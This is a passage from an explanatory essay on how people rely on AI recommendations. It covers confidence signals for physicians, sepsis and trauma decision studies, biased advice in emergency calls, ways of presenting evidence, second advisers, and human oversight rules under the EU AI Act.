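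The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second rated the specific recommendation with a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence score for the recommendation, and the software averaged the three scores. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

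Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016), so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or nearly twice the estimate. In the team's earlier trial, errors in half of the cases lowered scores by 14.0 points. That trial used different physicians and an older model, so comparing the two results doesn't show that the prompt undoes half of the harm.

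If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points on each of them. Some of it may have come from the other three, where a reassuring signal could have helped physicians accept correct advice. Everyone in the treatment group saw both parts of the prompt, so the effect may have come from the accuracy figure, the traffic light or the combination. Reading the prompt takes a physician a few seconds per case, but running three more models on every recommendation adds expense and delay.

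As in the emissions study, so many recommendations were wrong that people could also have done well by being suspicious of every recommendation. That approach would work much worse in a clinic where the software errs once in 20 cases.

### If the confidence signal is wrong

The traffic light is automated advice, and physicians can over-rely on it too. Suppose a physician catches 60% of wrong recommendations without the traffic light. With it, she studies red cases closely and catches 90% of the errors among them, but she checks the other cases less carefully and catches only 40% of their errors.

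| Errors marked red, out of ten | Errors she catches |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.5 |

In this example, a signal that marks fewer than four errors in ten does more harm than having no signal. The harm comes from errors that get no red light, because people relax when they see no warning, as operators in the alarm experiments did when an alarm was silent. A signal that never encouraged anyone to relax could only help, apart from the time wasted on false warnings. The trial's colour rule goes some way towards this, since green required 100% confidence and the usual safety warning stayed on the screen even then.

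The trial offers only limited reassurance about wrong signals. Researchers inserted the errors, and another model may easily recognise a mistake added to otherwise sound advice. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which is likely to repeat its own mistakes, and the other two may share them if they were trained on similar text. All three models could then be confident in the same wrong diagnosis.

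A direct test would include errors in both the recommendations and the signal, so that some correct recommendations carried a red light and some wrong ones a green light. The most important comparison is between wrong advice with a green light and the same advice with no light. The trial's protocol specified one prompted group and one unprompted group. This design can estimate how useful the signal was at its actual accuracy, but not how much harm an inaccurate signal would do.

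An average accuracy figure can also mislead. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They estimated that following its recommendations would have given better outcomes than the original doctors' choices. But this advantage disappeared in patients with several abnormal organ systems or a wide range of plausible treatments. A doctor who saw only the overall result would trust the system too much in these cases, where she most wanted help.

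### Information, options or a recommendation

Designers could supply organised information without a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated medical emergencies. They asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each worked through 12 cases based on real ones, with 30 seconds to decide after a spoken report of about a minute and a half. In three cases they had no AI. In another three, a display collected the findings during the report and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display added risk estimates and recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

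| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, compared with no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second comparison was statistically significant. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation made people reconsider, and some participants said it did. Other results in the paper make this doubtful as the main explanation. When people chose their final answer during the report, before any recommendation appeared, they were correct 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% in the information cases, although the displays were identical up to that point. Out of 408 decisions in the recommendation cases, only 15 changed from wrong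 to right after a correct recommendation appeared. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations. The recommendations may have helped, but chance or differences between the cases could account for much of the gap.

A softer alternative is to list several options, or rule some out, and leave the choice to the person. In their second study, Sivaraman and colleagues tested this by giving 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. The treatments combined different amounts of fluid with different doses of drugs that raise blood pressure, and five sepsis experts had rated every combination in advance.

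| Advice | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice was significantly better than no advice. The single recommendation did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid, the opposite of what one would expect if firmer advice always led to more over-reliance. Several physicians found it frustrating or confusing to receive opposing options, and 23 of those told what to avoid would have preferred to be told what to do.

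When given a single recommendation, the physicians chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and they were about as likely to do so when the recommendation was poor. But when it was poor, they also seemed to move more often to a treatment one step away from it, and these adjusted choices were often good. Such adjustments work only when the wrong advice is close to the right answer, so they can't help a hiring panel choosing between two candidates, where there is no intermediate option.

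Firm recommendations seem more dangerous when the AI system giving them is biased. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022) gave clinicians and lay people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and the researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Without AI advice, participants' decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for Black or Muslim men. When the system had the same bias but only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased.

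These participants decided fairly without help, so weaker advice did not make their decisions less fair. The sepsis physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time on their own, and they could check each recommendation against a detailed case. Whether to show a recommendation therefore depends on how well people decide without it and whether they can see its faults in a single case.

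### Evidence for both options and a list of omissions

None of these measures recovers a fact that the program left out. To recover it, the panel has to change how the program selects evidence, and the proposals for doing that are based much more on theory than on trials.

The simplest remedy is to require evidence for and against each finalist. Students who had read one side of a legal dispute became less one-sided when they first rated how strong the missing arguments were likely to be, so supplying the real arguments should help too. Mastrianni and colleagues showed physicians mock-ups that separated the reasons for and against a treatment. But several physicians preferred displays that highlighted abnormal and changing signs, and the experiment used a display of that kind, so it did not test two-sided evidence.

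Giving each side equal space can also mislead readers. In the earlier example with ten findings, suppose nine favour A and one favours B. Someone who read all ten would be 96% sure that A is better, but a summary with one finding on each side would leave a reader who trusts it only 50% sure. The program should also report the totals, nine and one, so that readers can see how the full set of findings is split.

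Another way to get both sides is to give each finalist an advocate. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between informed parties with opposed interests can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the right choice, provided the parties can't lie. With four lines each, A's advocate would present four findings and B's advocate one. A reader who took these at face value would be 77% sure of A, which is still too low but favors the right finalist. A company could build this from two copies of one model with opposite instructions, at roughly twice the running cost. Whether real panels would choose better with advocates is untested.

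The program could also state what it searched and what it omitted. "Four of ten findings shown" shows the reader that something is missing, but adding "Of the six omitted, one favours A and five favour B" lets her correct for it. Enke's hint about missing numbers reduced neglect but left most of it in place, so the more detailed note should work better, although this too is a prediction. The software should produce these notes from a log of the files it opened and the passages it used, because a language model writing them from memory may leave out the same facts again.

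A general warning that the summary may be incomplete would be a poor substitute, because labels and warnings did not clearly reduce steering in the experiments described earlier.

### Different orders and a second adviser

The panel can reduce order effects by giving its members the same documents in different orders. In the belief-adjustment example, the two orders led to final beliefs of 0.375 and 0.625, which average to the starting belief of 0.5. Each member is still influenced by the order she saw, but the errors partly cancel when the panel combines its scores, whereas a single order would bias everyone in the same direction.

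If four panel members are reviewing sixty applications ranked by an AI program, each member could start at a different quarter of the list, so that every application is among the first fifteen that someone reads. This adds almost no work if they intend to read all sixty. If they can read only twenty each, they lose whatever useful information the ranking contains by not following it. Varying the starting point should spread order effects more evenly across the applications, but its benefit to panels that use AI rankings is untested.

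More direct evidence supports using a second adviser. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the methods that improved reliance on AI. *Does More Advice Help?* by Zhuoran Lu and colleagues (2024), one of the experiments they drew on, found that always showing a second opinion reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Letting people request a second opinion could avoid the increase, at least under some conditions.

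A second adviser adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two advisers are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

| | Advisers disagree | Chance that they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 18% of cases | 1.2% |
| Half of their errors in common | 10% of cases | 5.6% |

Two chat assistants from different companies may still share many errors if they read the same summary. To protect against omissions, the second adviser has to work from the original files or from another source, such as a phone call to a referee. The experiments on second opinions tested a second recommendation, not a second selection of evidence, so this use of the method is again inferred from theory. The method can also fail in the discussion afterwards. AI facilitators that drew out more facts didn't reliably lead groups to better choices.

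### Relying on a human overseer

Laws often rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include programs that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

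These duties were due to begin in 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students reduced how often they followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed problems the aid failed to announce. Article 14 requires more than awareness for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because adding a second crew member who shared a screen with the first made no significant difference to errors in the flight simulation.

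In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. He concluded from research on human judgment that these policies mistakenly assume people can perform the oversight functions assigned to them, when they mostly can't. People often can't tell which recommendations are wrong, and when they overrule an algorithm they may make the decision worse or less fair.

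His second objection is that an agency can promise that an official will review each decision, and so adopt a flawed algorithm it could not otherwise have justified. The promise gives the public a false sense of security, and when harm follows, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official. Human oversight may then leave people worse protected than a rule stating openly that the software would decide.

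A defender of Article 14 can reply that imperfect oversight is still worth having. When the sepsis physicians saw a single recommendation, they chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Following the recommendation every time would have been optimal in only 31.8%, so the physicians removed a large share of the system's errors. The Act also has separate requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, so it doesn't depend on the overseer alone. And a person can respond to circumstances that nobody anticipated when the system was built, or listen to someone who challenges a decision.

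This reply refutes the claim that oversight never works, but it doesn't show that a given agency's overseers will do as well as 228 critical care specialists who had detailed notes and about two minutes per case. Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that evidence supports their planned oversight, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

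The European Commission's research centre tested how human oversight of AI affects discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues describe asking 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

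The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

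The two experiments are easier to reconcile when we consider what an overseer can see. A physician can compare a recommended dose with the patient's blood pressure, but a recruiter who sees a program rank one qualified man above one qualified woman cannot tell whether it would still have ranked him higher if their names had been swapped. Suppose a program recommends 60% of equally qualified men and 50% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who reviews ten of each will see about six men and five women recommended, a difference that chance often produces. Among a thousand of each, about 600 men and 500 women would be recommended, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Someone therefore has to examine the totals, however carefully recruiters review individual files.

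An employer can measure how often its overseers catch errors that are visible in a single case. Airport security staff have long used scanners that insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, which lets managers see how often screeners spot them. A hiring department could similarly plant 40 wrong recommendations among a program's real ones and remove them before anyone acted on them. If reviewers caught 12, the department would know that they catch roughly 30% of errors of that kind. If the program made such errors for 5% of applicants, 3.5% of applicants would still receive wrong decisions after review, even if the reviewers never overruled a correct recommendation.
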